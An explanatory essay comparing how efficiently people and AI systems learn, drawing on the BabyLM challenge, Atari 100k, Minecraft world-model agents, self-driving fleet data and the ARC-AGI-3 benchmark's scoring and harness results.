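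Patel measures the same experience in tokens and estimates that a person receives tens to hundreds of billions by adulthood, which would still be far less than the models receive. Over about 380 million waking seconds, 100 billion tokens is about 260 per second, roughly what an image model might use to encode one small picture. The corrected calculation uses a figure of 12 million bits per second. Whether a child receives more or less data than a language model therefore depends on how much visual detail one counts, and nobody knows how much of that detail the brain uses for learning.

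### Blind and deaf people

Studying people who are born blind avoids this problem. Patel argues that they may be less familiar with what they would have seen, but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. If visual data were the main reason people learn language and reasoning so efficiently, blind children should need far more words than sighted children, or end up much less capable.

Estimates vary on how much data a blind child loses. By some estimates, more than 99% of the information that reaches the brain from the senses comes through the eyes. A child blind from birth would then receive less than 3 terabytes by the age of 12, compared with about 20 terabytes in a corpus of 40 trillion tokens. By other estimates, hearing, touch, balance and the sense of one's own movements together supply about as much information as vision, so a blind child would still receive hundreds of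 terabytes.

Patel's second argument concerns deaf people who communicate by signing and reading. A deaf child can take in signs only while looking at the signer, so can't overhear a conversation in the next room. Patel concludes that deaf people learn from far fewer than 200 million words, although he gives no count.

These arguments are convincing against the view that intelligence requires a huge volume of visual data, but they don't show that a person could learn from text alone. A blind child still handles objects and talks about them with other people, and a deaf child can see what others are signing about. Deafblind people are a harder case for the sensory explanation because they lack both senses that carry most information about distant things, but few have lacked both since birth. Helen Keller, the best-known example, could see and hear until she was 19 months old.

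### Evolution as earlier training

Another objection is that the comparison leaves out evolution. A language model begins pretraining with random weights, whereas a newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. In terms of Chollet's formula, the newborn has stronger priors than the model.

Patel replies that the genome is too small to contain the results of anything like pretraining. The human genome has about three billion base pairs, each one of four letters, so it can hold at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. Patel's figure of 3 gigabytes allows a byte per letter. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its nerve cells, so even if the genome did nothing except set the strengths of those connections, it would have only one bit for every 17,000 of them. People must therefore acquire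 most of the equivalent of a model's weights during their lives.

Evolution may still have contributed a lot. The code that specifies a language model's architecture and learning rule is also very short, yet changing it can greatly affect how much data the model needs. Patel himself suggests that evolution found good settings for the brain's learning process and good loss functions, which are the measures of error that learning reduces. Frank writes that some psychologists believe infants are born with core knowledge of objects, agents and events, while others believe the brain's structure lets them acquire it quickly. All of these could fit into a few megabytes, so the genome argument rules out inherited weights but not strong priors.

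If evolution counts as part of human learning, the research that led to a model should count as part of the model's learning. Engineers developed current designs by training thousands of earlier models and discarding what didn't work, but a model's token count excludes the data used in those experiments. For forecasting, the origin of people's priors matters less than whether engineers can find equally good ones. People learn language from 30 million words, so such priors can exist, but this doesn't show how hard they are to discover.

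Patel adds that evolution can't explain why pretrained models still need many expert examples for each new skill. Others attribute part of the gap to the brain's size, since larger networks need less data, but Patel argues that, based on scaling laws, this effect is far too small to account for it.

In 1965, Noam Chomsky argued that the sentences a child hears are compatible with infinitely many grammars, yet children reliably settle on the right one. He inferred that they are born with constraints specific to language, an inherited prior he called universal grammar. A language model has no such constraints built in. If one could learn grammar from only as many words as a child hears, it would show that grammar can be learned statistically without them.

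### The BabyLM challenge

A group of linguists and computer scientists set up the BabyLM challenge in 2023 to find out what models can learn from the amount of language a child hears. They fix the amount of data and compare the resulting skill, rather than comparing the data behind two different levels of skill. Teams train a model from scratch on at most 100 million words in one track, or 10 million in another. The organizers describe the larger limit as similar to what a 13-year-old has heard, and calculate that Chinchilla, a language model from 2022, was trained on more than 10,000 times as much. Ten million words is less than a year of language at Patel's rate.

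*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) describes the corpus that the organisers supply. About 28% of its 100 million words are transcripts of conversations with children, 26% are children's stories, 22% are film subtitles and 15% are from a simplified version of Wikipedia. Most of the rest is conversation between adults. Teams may replace any of it with their own text. Since 2025 they have also had to limit the total number of words a model reads, including repeats, to ten times the size of the corpus. Models that reread the text more often had done better in 2024, and the organisers considered hundreds of repetitions unrealistic for a child.

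The main grammar test, BLiMP, consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The keys are on the table" and "The keys is on the table". The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would get 50%. Other tests measure general knowledge, whether a model can track objects as someone moves them between boxes, and how well it answers questions about a passage after extra training. Separate "human-likeness" tests measure, for example, whether people read a word more slowly when the model gives it a low probability.

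### Which methods work

The best entries have mostly changed the training task or the network's design. The 2023 winner, ELC-BERT, let each layer draw on a combination of all the earlier layers, not just the one below. The 2024 winner, GPT-BERT, alternated between predicting the next word and filling in hidden words, using the same text for both. In 2025, one of the winning methods hid the words that the model was currently worst at predicting.

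*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of that round, in which 15 teams submitted 32 models. The organisers also trained baseline models for comparison, including new versions of GPT-BERT. The table gives each track's highest average score on the language tasks, excluding the human-likeness tests.

| Track in 2025 | Best new entry | Best baseline |
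|---|---|---|
| 100 million words | 58.4 | 63.0 |
| 10 million words | 58.3 | 57.3 |
| Text with images | 49.0 | 55.8 |
| Interaction with a larger model | 54.4 | 54.1 |

With 100 million words, no new entry matched the previous year's method. Among the baselines, ten times as many words raised the best GPT-BERT score by only 5.7 points, from 57.3 to 63.0.

The challenge also allows a rough test of popular explanations for why children learn so efficiently. One is that adults speak to children in a simplified way and gradually make their sentences more complex. Many teams have tried to imitate this by presenting simple text first, which was again the most common approach in 2025. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, find that ordering text by hand doesn't consistently improve the results, and that replacing ordinary text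 with more realistic material for children has mixed effects. They calculate that only about 10% of GPT-BERT's training text in 2024 was speech addressed to children. A third came from educational web pages and another third from Cosmopedia, a collection written by a large language model. That model had learned from far more than 100 million words, so the official budget understates the data behind GPT-BERT's result.

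The organisers also added a track with captioned images in 2024 to test whether seeing things helps. No entry that year or the next beat their baselines, and in 2025 even those baselines scored below GPT-BERT on language. An interaction track, introduced in 2025, let a larger model correct or grade a smaller one's writing, much as a parent responds to a child. According to Choshen and colleagues, none of its entries beat the models trained on text alone. The organisers have since merged both tracks into the main ones.

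These failures are only weak evidence against the sensory and social explanations. A captioned photograph is a poor substitute for picking up a cup while someone names it. The image track used a fixed program to convert the pictures into numbers, and Charpentier and colleagues acknowledge that this may have held the models back. Half of the track's 100 million words were captions, which left less ordinary text to learn from. The failures show only that no one has yet found an easy way to give a model whatever children gain from seeing and interacting.

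The 2026 round has not finished. On 8 September, the highest score on the public leaderboard for models trained on 10 million words was 42.25 out of 100, from a team at Zhejiang University. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe their method in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*. Suppose a passage says that someone moved a key from a drawer to a box, and the model later has to fill in where the key is. Nearby words often reveal the answer, so the model gets little practice in using the earlier sentence. The team hid more of these nearby clues, trained the model on selected words, and took steps to preserve its predictions on ordinary text. The model scored 0.23 points higher than their previous one, and the best entry from another team scored 41.80.

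Yang and colleagues say that their AI system, Qiushi Engine, carried out the research autonomously, from reading the literature to designing and running the experiments. If their account of their own system is right, an AI system has already made a tiny improvement in sample efficiency.

Models' scores differ widely between abilities, which the overall score does not show. Across ten leading entries, BLiMP scores ranged from 67% to 73%. On a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would score 37.5%, scores ranged from 36% to 41%. On object tracking, they ranged from 17% to 29%, and guessing would have scored 20% on the organisers' 2025 version of the test. So after 10 million words, the models have learned a good deal of grammar but very little about the physical world. Their grammar improves further with 100 million words. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) gives 80.75% as the best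 English BLiMP score on the public leaderboard in early May.

### What counts as equal performance

Grammar tests suggest that the data gap could be much smaller than the token counts imply. Charpentier and colleagues find that some models trained on 100 million words score about as well on BLiMP, a grammar test, as a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama that Meta trained on trillions of tokens. If only BLiMP mattered, dividing the size of Llama's corpus by the number of words a child encounters would overstate the data that a language model needs by a factor of at least 10,000.

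But BLiMP may be too easy a test of what a child knows. Bazin and colleagues discuss the objection that a person can judge a single sentence, whereas the model only has to rank two nearly identical ones. Another objection is that the probability a model gives a sentence depends mostly on its meaning, so the score may not isolate grammar. Several of the best small models can only fill in missing words, and Bazin and colleagues argue that a model of human language should also be able to produce sentences. They also note that small models typically read their corpus several times, while children hear each sentence once. The organisers originally replied that people can replay what they have heard in memory, but Bazin and colleagues see no justification for equating this with rereading the text. They judge that models trained on realistic amounts of language generally remain below human level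 even on grammar.

The gap is wider on other tests. On the tasks that require understanding a passage, the small models score below both people and the large Llama model. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study by Askari and colleagues in which models trained on 100 million words were much worse than children at telling when someone had broken a conversational maxim. These maxims include the expectations that a speaker will be relevant and give enough information.

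Children and language models can learn similar vocabularies in different orders. Researchers estimate when children learn a word by asking parents and finding the age at which half of the children know it. Fyshe reports that children tend to learn nouns from their daily lives first, such as "mommy" and "bottle", while language models begin with the most frequent words, such as "on" and "his". A model could therefore be ahead of a child on one list of words and behind on another at the same point in its training.

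On some tests, people are less efficient learners than language models. Language models are better than people at predicting the next word of a text, which is the task they are pretrained on, and no realistic amount of reading would bring a person up to their level. Frank warns that researchers usually give language models complex reasoning problems but give young children simple tasks with plenty of help. He recommends giving both the same tests, but most experiments with children rely on pictures, objects or gestures that a text-only model can't use.

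For research, the most relevant of these abilities is probably learning something new from a few examples or a short explanation. Children can do this after hearing a few million to a few tens of millions of words. In 2025 the organisers of BabyLM considered replacing the extra training in some of their tests with zero-shot prompts, which pose a task without examples, but Charpentier and colleagues concluded that training on so little data does not produce robust in-context learning. They cite Olsson and colleagues, who found that a mechanism required for in-context learning appears only after a model has been trained on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

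That finding allows a rough estimate of the efficiency ratio for this one ability. The model needs about 1.9 to 3.8 billion words before the mechanism appears, and by Frank's bounds a five-year-old has heard between 6 and 60 million, so the ratio is between 30 and 600. This is a lower bound, because a model that has only just acquired the mechanism is much worse than a five-year-old at learning a new game. It is still thousands of times smaller than a million. A forecaster would want to know how much more data models need to match the five-year-old, rather than the total size of their corpora.

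## Comparing how people and machines learn games and driving

Video games allow a more direct comparison than language because researchers can give a person and a program the same game and the same amount of play, then compare their scores. On one common test, the best program beats the human score in more than half of the games. People seem more sample-efficient at driving, however, since a teenager learns in a few dozen hours while autonomous fleets have driven hundreds of millions of miles. Both comparisons depend on whether simulator practice counts and on what each learner knew beforehand.

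### Two hours of Atari

In the Atari 100k benchmark, a program has 100,000 actions in which to learn each of 26 games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s. It holds each action for four frames, so it plays through 400,000 frames, or just under two hours at 60 frames a second. As Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox (2026) explain in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale*, the selection leaves out games that demand advanced exploration or memory, which favours the programs somewhat. The score in each game is

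(agent − random) / (human − random)

A program that presses buttons at random gets 0, and one that matches the human reference gets 1. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) attributes the reference scores to a professional player, and *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes them as what a person achieves with two hours of play. The person and the program therefore had about the same amount of practice at each game.

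In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, random play earns 307.3 points and the human reference is 6,951.6. The program EfficientZero V2 (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) earned 2,251.0, so its score is (2,251.0 − 307.3)/(6,951.6 − 307.3), or 0.29. In Breakout, where the human reference is only 30.5 points, it earned 400.1 and scored 13.8.

Earlier programs needed far more play. DQN's 200 million frames per game were 500 times the Atari 100k budget, or about 39 days of nonstop play. Wang and colleagues list what several programs achieve with only 400,000 frames:

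| Program | Year | Mean score | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimPLe | 2019 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| MuZero | 2019 | 0.56 | 0.23 |
| SPR | 2020 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| EfficientZero | 2021 | 1.95 | 1.09 |
| BBF | 2023 | 2.25 | 0.92 |
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 2.43 | 1.29 |

The averages for EfficientZero V2 are slightly wrong. Applying the formula to its 26 published game scores gives a mean of 2.68 and a median of 1.23.

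Five of the 26 games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) also account for two thirds of EfficientZero V2's mean score. Without them, the mean falls to 1.08. The program beats the human reference in only 15 games. It scored about 100 points in Private Eye, compared with 69,571 for the human reference, and 1,974 in Seaquest, compared with 42,055. The human reference beats every program in the paper's comparison in nine games, most of which give few rewards or require the player to explore a large maze.

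Freeway, in which a chicken has to cross a busy road, shows why rare rewards make learning hard. The player earns nothing until the chicken reaches the other side, and a program that moves at random almost never gets it there. EfficientZero V2 scored zero. *DyMoDreamer* (2025) made its program's choices much less random in this one game, which helps the program learn but relies on the developers' insight into the problem.

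Atari 100k fixes the amount of practice and compares scores, so it doesn't directly measure the efficiency ratio. If a program beats the human reference score, it needed no more play than the person to reach that score, so the ratio is at most 1. If it falls short, the ratio is greater than 1, but the test can't measure by how much.

Progress on the average score appears to have stalled since 2024. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) still names EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art. *Simulus* (2025) reports a mean of 1.65, and *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) reports 1.62. Some researchers aren't trying to use less data, and *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) still trains its programs on 200 million frames per game.

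Feigenbaum and colleagues improved on BBF, a program without a simulator, by training five copies of its network and averaging their estimates. They report that the interquartile mean, which is the average of the middle half of the results and so ignores extreme games, rose from 0.84 to 0.96 with about eight times the computation. They ran both versions with fewer updates per action than BBF's best setting, so more computation might raise both scores. EfficientZero V2's published game scores give an interquartile mean of roughly 1.26.

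### How a few real moves become many simulated ones

EfficientZero V2 learns a world model, a simulator of the game built from its own experience. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers called a state. Another takes a state and an action and predicts the next state and the reward. A third picks out promising actions, and a fourth estimates how many points a state will eventually lead to.

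Before each move, the program picks several candidate actions and simulates what would follow. It discards the weaker candidates and uses its remaining simulations on the better ones until it selects one, which it plays in the real game. The actual result helps correct the simulator, and the outcome of the search trains the network that suggests actions, so the next search starts from better suggestions. In simulated robot-control tasks, EfficientZero V2 evaluates 32 imagined states per decision, so 100,000 real actions involve 3.2 million imagined states.

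Replay extracts still more from the same experience by storing it and training on it repeatedly. However, an old record reflects the play of a weaker version of the program, so it is a poor guide to what the current version could achieve. EfficientZero V2 therefore returns to the stored situation, runs a new search with its current networks and learns from that result instead. A bad simulator would make these estimates worse, since its errors can build up from one imagined step to the next. Wang and colleagues reduce this risk by relying more on real rewards early in training and for recent experience.

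Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) go further in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*. Their agent, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in the building game Minecraft without playing the real game during training. A player needs more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions to get a diamond. The training had three stages:

1. The world model learned to predict video of the game, using about 2,500 hours of recordings of people playing.
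2. The researchers added networks that predict the player's next action and the reward, so the agent could imitate the people in the recordings.
3. The agent practised inside the world model. Each attempt began from a recorded moment and continued with events that the model generated. The researchers left the world model itself unchanged and updated only the parts that choose actions and estimate future rewards.

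Dreamer 4 was the first agent to get diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recordings, and it used a hundredth as much data as VPT, an earlier agent from OpenAI. Its world model learned most of what it needed to predict the effects of actions even when only 100 of the 2,500 hours of recordings included the players' keystrokes.

The previous version, DreamerV3, learned by playing. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that every DreamerV3 agent found diamonds within 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's usual 20 steps a second. It also says that experienced players take about 20 minutes. Dividing 58 days by 20 minutes doesn't give an efficiency ratio, because the 20 minutes doesn't include the time those players spent learning the task.

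Dreamer 4 is also hard to place on a single scale. It learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play and a great deal of simulated practice, without acting in the real game. Counting only real actions would make it infinitely efficient, even though the recordings came from people who already knew what to do.

### Whether simulated practice counts

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, argues that the comparison should include simulated practice. He gives the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing 40 million games against itself. If someone showed that it had needed only 100 of these to learn the rules and could have played the rest "in its head", Byrnes would find that interesting but would still consider the 40 million games an important fact about how AlphaZero learns. He adds that people mostly don't pay attention to their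 surroundings while they replay a memory or work through a chess position. Mental practice therefore takes the place of new experience in people, whereas a computer can run thousands of simulated steps between two real ones.

The LessWrong essay that Byrnes was answering emphasises the cost of real experience. It argues that if a factory can afford to let a robot make 1,000 real attempts at a job, it matters little if the robot also needs ten million simulated ones. Byrnes agrees that such methods are useful when computation is plentiful and data is limited, but he denies that they make the program's learning comparable to a person's.

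People could be doing something similar without noticing. A commenter on the essay suggested that the brain might run simulations much faster than real time, but Byrnes found this implausible. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* provides some relevant evidence. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked 238 people to judge the likely outcomes of board games they had not played, then compared the answers with those of several computer models. The best match, a model that looks one move ahead and simulates about six games, accounted for 81% of the variation in people's average judgements. A much deeper search evaluated nearly 10,000 times as many positions but accounted for only 60%.

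This suggests that people run very few simulations when they first think about a new game, which supports Byrnes's view. But the participants were making quick judgements about variants of noughts and crosses, not acquiring a skill over weeks. The study also did not measure how much the brain's replay of recent experience in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory, contributes to learning.

Someone deciding whether a robot can learn a job from a week of trials needs the number of real attempts, but someone asking whether a program learns as people do should also count the simulated ones. Counting them changes the answer for EfficientZero V2, which matches or beats people in many games after the same two hours of play, but only by simulating millions of moves, which people probably don't do.

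### What people already know about a new game

The two hours also exclude everything a person learned before playing. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tried to measure how much this earlier learning helps. They built a game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and reaches a door. They gave players no instructions. They then changed the game's appearance or controls while keeping the same layout and solution, and recruited 120 new players for each version.

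| Change to the game | Average time to finish (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8 |
| Screen turned on its side, so that things fall sideways | about 3 |
| Arrow keys reversed | about 3 |
| Ladders require an unusual sequence of keys | 3.6 |
| Plain blocks replace the objects | 4.3 |
| Background hides where one can stand or climb | 4.7 |
| Objects have misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 |
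| No two platforms or ladders look alike | 7.6 |
| Decoy blocks hide which things are objects | 7.7 |
| All the visual cues about objects hidden at once | 20 |

In the last version, players moved almost at random and died 40 times on average, compared with about three in the original. Many said they could finish only by memorising the route. So many gave up that the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25. If the players who gave up were the slower ones, the 20-minute average understates the difficulty.

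To check whether the masked versions were simply harder to see, Dubey and colleagues trained a reinforcement learning program on similar versions of a smaller game. Hiding what the objects were, where they were or what one could climb made no significant difference to the program. It took nearly twice as long only when similar things no longer looked similar, probably because its type of network is built to treat the same pattern the same way anywhere on the screen. The results support the view that people slowed down because they could no longer use their prior knowledge.

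These cues appear to explain only part of the gap. People finished the smaller game in about 3,000 actions, or 6,500 after the researchers changed its appearance. The program needed about 4 million either way, so the efficiency ratio fell from about 1,300 to 600. If hiding all the cues slowed people elevenfold, as it did in the larger game, they would need about 33,000 actions, and the ratio would still be around 120.

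The experiment can't show what explains the remaining factor of 120. People still knew that objects fall, that the left arrow usually moves a character left and that games have goals. They may also have learned faster from what they saw. The researchers made an even harder version with reversed gravity and scrambled keys, and struggled to finish it themselves despite playing an earlier version hundreds of times. But nobody can remove all of an adult's knowledge and measure what is left. The program's design also dates from 2017, and the researchers averaged only the runs in which it succeeded, so 120 doesn't measure how far today's programs lag behind people.

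The experiment also does not show whether people inherit these priors or learn them. Dubey and colleagues point out that infants have a basic notion of objects at two months, but cannot judge which surfaces are safe to walk on until about 18 months. Removing the priors that appear earliest slowed players most, which is compatible with either explanation.

Prior knowledge can also mislead. In another of their games, 30 people saw a robot and a princess, assumed the aim was to reach her, and went straight there, which ended the game. A program that moved at random found hidden rewards along the way and earned almost four times as much.

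Researchers can also give a program the priors that people have. In *Language and Experience*, Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025) build on theory-based reinforcement learning, which they describe as achieving human-like sample efficiency. Their program represents a game as types of objects, effects of collisions, and conditions for winning and losing. It writes possible sets of rules as short programs, keeps those that best explain its observations, and uses them to plan. A game with only five objects allows more than 10²⁰ sets of rules, but the program has to search only among rules of the right kind.

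These priors fit the test unusually well because the researchers defined the games in the same language that the program uses to describe rules. The program also receives a list of objects and events, so it doesn't have to find them in an image. The approach shows that suitable priors can make learning very efficient, but not that people learn this way. In Chollet's formula, much of the program's advantage would count as priors.

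### Thirty hours of driving lessons

A teenager typically learns to drive with 20 to 30 hours of practice. At an average of 30 miles an hour, 30 hours is 900 miles. According to the LessWrong essay, Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion miles with its supervised self-driving software. The table also shows the comparison if every hour a 16-year-old has been awake is counted, which is about 93,000 hours at 16 hours a day.

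| Human experience counted | Waymo's miles ÷ human experience | Tesla's miles ÷ human experience |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hours of driving | 220,000 | 11 million |
| All waking hours to age 16 | 70 | 3,600 |

The first row leaves out a lot of relevant learning, because a teenager who has never driven already knows how objects move, what a pedestrian might do and what a red light means. The second row counts too much, since most of a childhood has little to do with driving.

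The fleet figures show how far the cars have driven, not how much driving the software needed to learn. Some of those miles may have taught it almost nothing, but the figures also leave out simulated driving. Waymo trains its software on billions of miles inside a world model, and Tesla uses a world model too. New teenage drivers and the software also don't reach the same standard. The teenagers crash much more often than experienced drivers, and a company could not run a driverless taxi service with a teenager's safety record.

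The essay adds that self-driving software has to run on a small computer. The Tesla hardware it describes has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion four-bit weights. If each synapse counts as a weight, the brain is about 3,000 times larger. Larger networks tend to need less data, so a small one in a car might need many more miles to learn to drive equally well.

This could explain part of the gap, but probably less than the factor of 3,000 suggests, because a synapse may not be equivalent to a weight and much of the brain does things other than drive. Larger networks also don't always learn more from limited experience. When Feigenbaum and colleagues widened BBF's network to about five times its original number of weights without other changes, its Atari score fell from 0.84 to 0.72. The limit on size applies only to the software in the car, so a company could train a much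 larger network in a data centre and test in a simulator whether it learned from fewer miles.

Byrnes agrees that comparing a teenager's 30 hours of lessons with the fleets' data is unfair, because the teenager has years of earlier experience, but he argues that machines would do worse even in a fair comparison. He says that no known general learning algorithm would drive as well as a person after the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, followed by 30 hours of driving with minimal instruction. If one could, he thinks someone would already have used it, since this would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have had to do.

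The last step is less certain than the rest. No company sells such a system, but that doesn't prove it couldn't work, because the experiment might be very expensive and the resulting network might not fit in a car. Byrnes rejects both explanations. The essay's author concedes that some ideas are still missing, especially for learning a world model that carries over to new tasks, but expects them to resemble existing methods and require more computation.

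The author estimates a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person does, using about two years of varied real driving and perhaps some other standard techniques. The larger model would need more than 1,000 times the memory of Tesla's onboard computer. Two years of nonstop driving is about 17,500 hours, which is nearly 600 times as long as the teenager's lessons but less than a fifth of the teenager's waking life.

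## Measuring how fast trained models learn an unfamiliar task

Comparisons of how people and machines learn language, games and driving are all difficult because so much depends on the learner's earlier experience. One way around this is to treat everything a trained model knows as its prior, give it a task it has never seen, and count only the new experience it needs. This is closer to what a forecaster wants to know about research, where an experienced researcher works on new problems. The result depends on whether the model learns in its working memory or in its weights.

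### Learning in the prompt and learning in the weights

In-context learning, which leaves the weights unchanged, may need only a handful of samples. But the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, limits how much it can learn this way, and what it learns is lost when the session ends unless someone saves it. Training changes the weights, so what the model learns lasts and is present in every copy. But each update changes the weights only slightly, so developers use far more samples.

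In an earlier essay, Dwarkesh Patel described writing a piece with a model, paragraph by paragraph. The model's first few suggestions were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed it to the model, the next suggestions were good, but by the end of the session the model had lost what it had learned about his style. Patel compares this to teaching the saxophone by sending each pupil away after one mistake and giving the next pupil written advice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, replying in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, thinks a file of well-chosen examples in the prompt could solve much of the problem.

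Learning a task and retaining it are less separate in people than in these models. Someone who works out a new game in an afternoon will still know most of it a week later. A test of in-context learning therefore counts learning that the model won't retain. A count of training samples has the opposite bias, because it can include samples that only make permanent something the model could already do with a good prompt.

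### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is the most prominent test of in-context learning in unfamiliar environments. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid with 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. In the public game BP35, for example, the player has to find out that clicking a green support removes it and that gravity can point upwards. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reactions don't help.

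Each game has several levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine the rules of earlier levels. The designers allowed only knowledge that people acquire very early, about objects, shapes, simple physics and things that act with a purpose. They left out letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". To check that two games were different enough, they asked whether one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. This test applies the idea behind Kolmogorov complexity.

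ARC Prize has published 25 of the games. It uses another 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, and keeps the last 55 for its competition. The unpublished games are harder and share few rules with the public ones.

### The human baseline

ARC Prize tested 486 members of the public in San Francisco in 90-minute sessions. Each received $115 to $140, plus $5 for every game solved. Ten people tried each game without instructions. Staff prompted them to finish after 20 minutes and stopped them after 30. Each person could attempt each game only once because, as ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains, a second attempt would measure memorisation as well as learning.

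A game entered the benchmark only if at least two of the ten people completed every level. ARC Prize bases its claim that people can solve 100% of the games on this rule, so the claim doesn't mean that a typical person can. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by how many actions they used and takes the upper median as the baseline, which is the third-best of four or five people. Those who gave up don't affect the baseline. The forum post *momom2's shortform* objects that these choices guarantee high human scores.

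The objection is fair when applied to the headline claim. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but the records are public. A score of 100% therefore means finishing every level at the pace of a typical successful player, which is well above average.

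### The scoring rule

ARC Prize calls its measure relative human action efficiency. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the agent completes the level in a actions, the level score is

S = [min(1.15, h/a)]²

If the person needs 20 actions and the agent 40, the agent's efficiency ratio, counted in actions, is 2, and it scores (20/40)², or 25%. The designers chose squaring to penalise trial and error. An agent that needs 100 actions scores 4%, which is about the lowest possible score for a completed level, because ARC Prize stops the agent at five times the human count.

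An agent that needs only 10 actions is twice as efficient as the person, but the cap limits the ratio to 1.15. The formula then gives 1.15², or 132%. The paper's text instead gives the maximum as 115%, which would be correct if the cap applied after squaring.

Later levels count for more. In a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, level l has weight l, and the score for the game is

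E = min[ (1 + … + k)/(1 + … + n), (1·S₁ + … + k·S_k)/(1 + … + n) ]

The first term prevents an agent from making up for unfinished levels by doing the easy ones very quickly. The benchmark score is the average of E over all games. An invented game with five levels and a human baseline of 20 actions on each shows how the rule works:

| Level | Weight | Agent's actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|
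| 1 | 1/15 | 40 | 25% |
| 2 | 2/15 | 20 | 100% |
| 3 | 3/15 | 10 | 132% |
| 4 | 4/15 | 25 | 64% |
| 5 | 5/15 | not completed | 0% |

The weighted average is 58.5%. This is below the limit of 66.7% (10/15) for completing four of the five levels, so it is the agent's score for the game. The paper uses five levels in its explanation, but *Schema* (2026) counts 183 levels in the 25 public games, or about seven each.

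One can't convert a benchmark score back into an efficiency ratio. An agent that completes every level but takes 1.8 times as many actions as people scores about 30%, and so does an agent that matches people on levels that carry 30% of the total weight and fails the rest.

The number of actions is also an imperfect measure of learning, although *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) treats action efficiency and learning efficiency as the same thing. Suppose the level that takes the person 20 actions and the agent 40 would take 15 for someone who already knew the rules. The person then spent 5 actions on learning and the agent spent 25, so the agent used five times as many actions to learn, though only twice as many in total.

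### Scores from March to September 2026

ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that the original scoring rule used the second-best of the ten players as the baseline and gave no credit for beating that player. Under that rule, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview led with 0.37%, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.25%. After ARC Prize changed the rule in April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%.

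By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% on 24 July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. All of these results are for the semi-private games with what ARC Prize now calls its Standard harness. A harness is the software that shows a model each screen and passes its moves back to the game. With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 99.9%.

### What the gap between harnesses measures

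A model may write a long chain of hidden reasoning before each move. OpenAI found that the Standard harness discards this reasoning after every action and keeps only the model's visible notes and its record of moves. The model then has to rely on brief notes to work out why it made its last move. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness also deletes the oldest part.

The Provider Adapter preserves the hidden reasoning and summarises older material instead of deleting it. When OpenAI tested similar settings on GPT-5.6 Sol in July, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also wrote a sixth as much text, because it no longer had to work out the game again before each move.

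ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and costs for six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Approximate cost, Standard harness | Approximate cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
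| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra does better with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from how much of its own work the model can remember, rather than how much it reasons about each move. This might also explain why Astra scores higher with no reasoning effort than with low effort in the Standard harness. A model that does no hidden reasoning may do more of its thinking in the visible notes, which the harness keeps.

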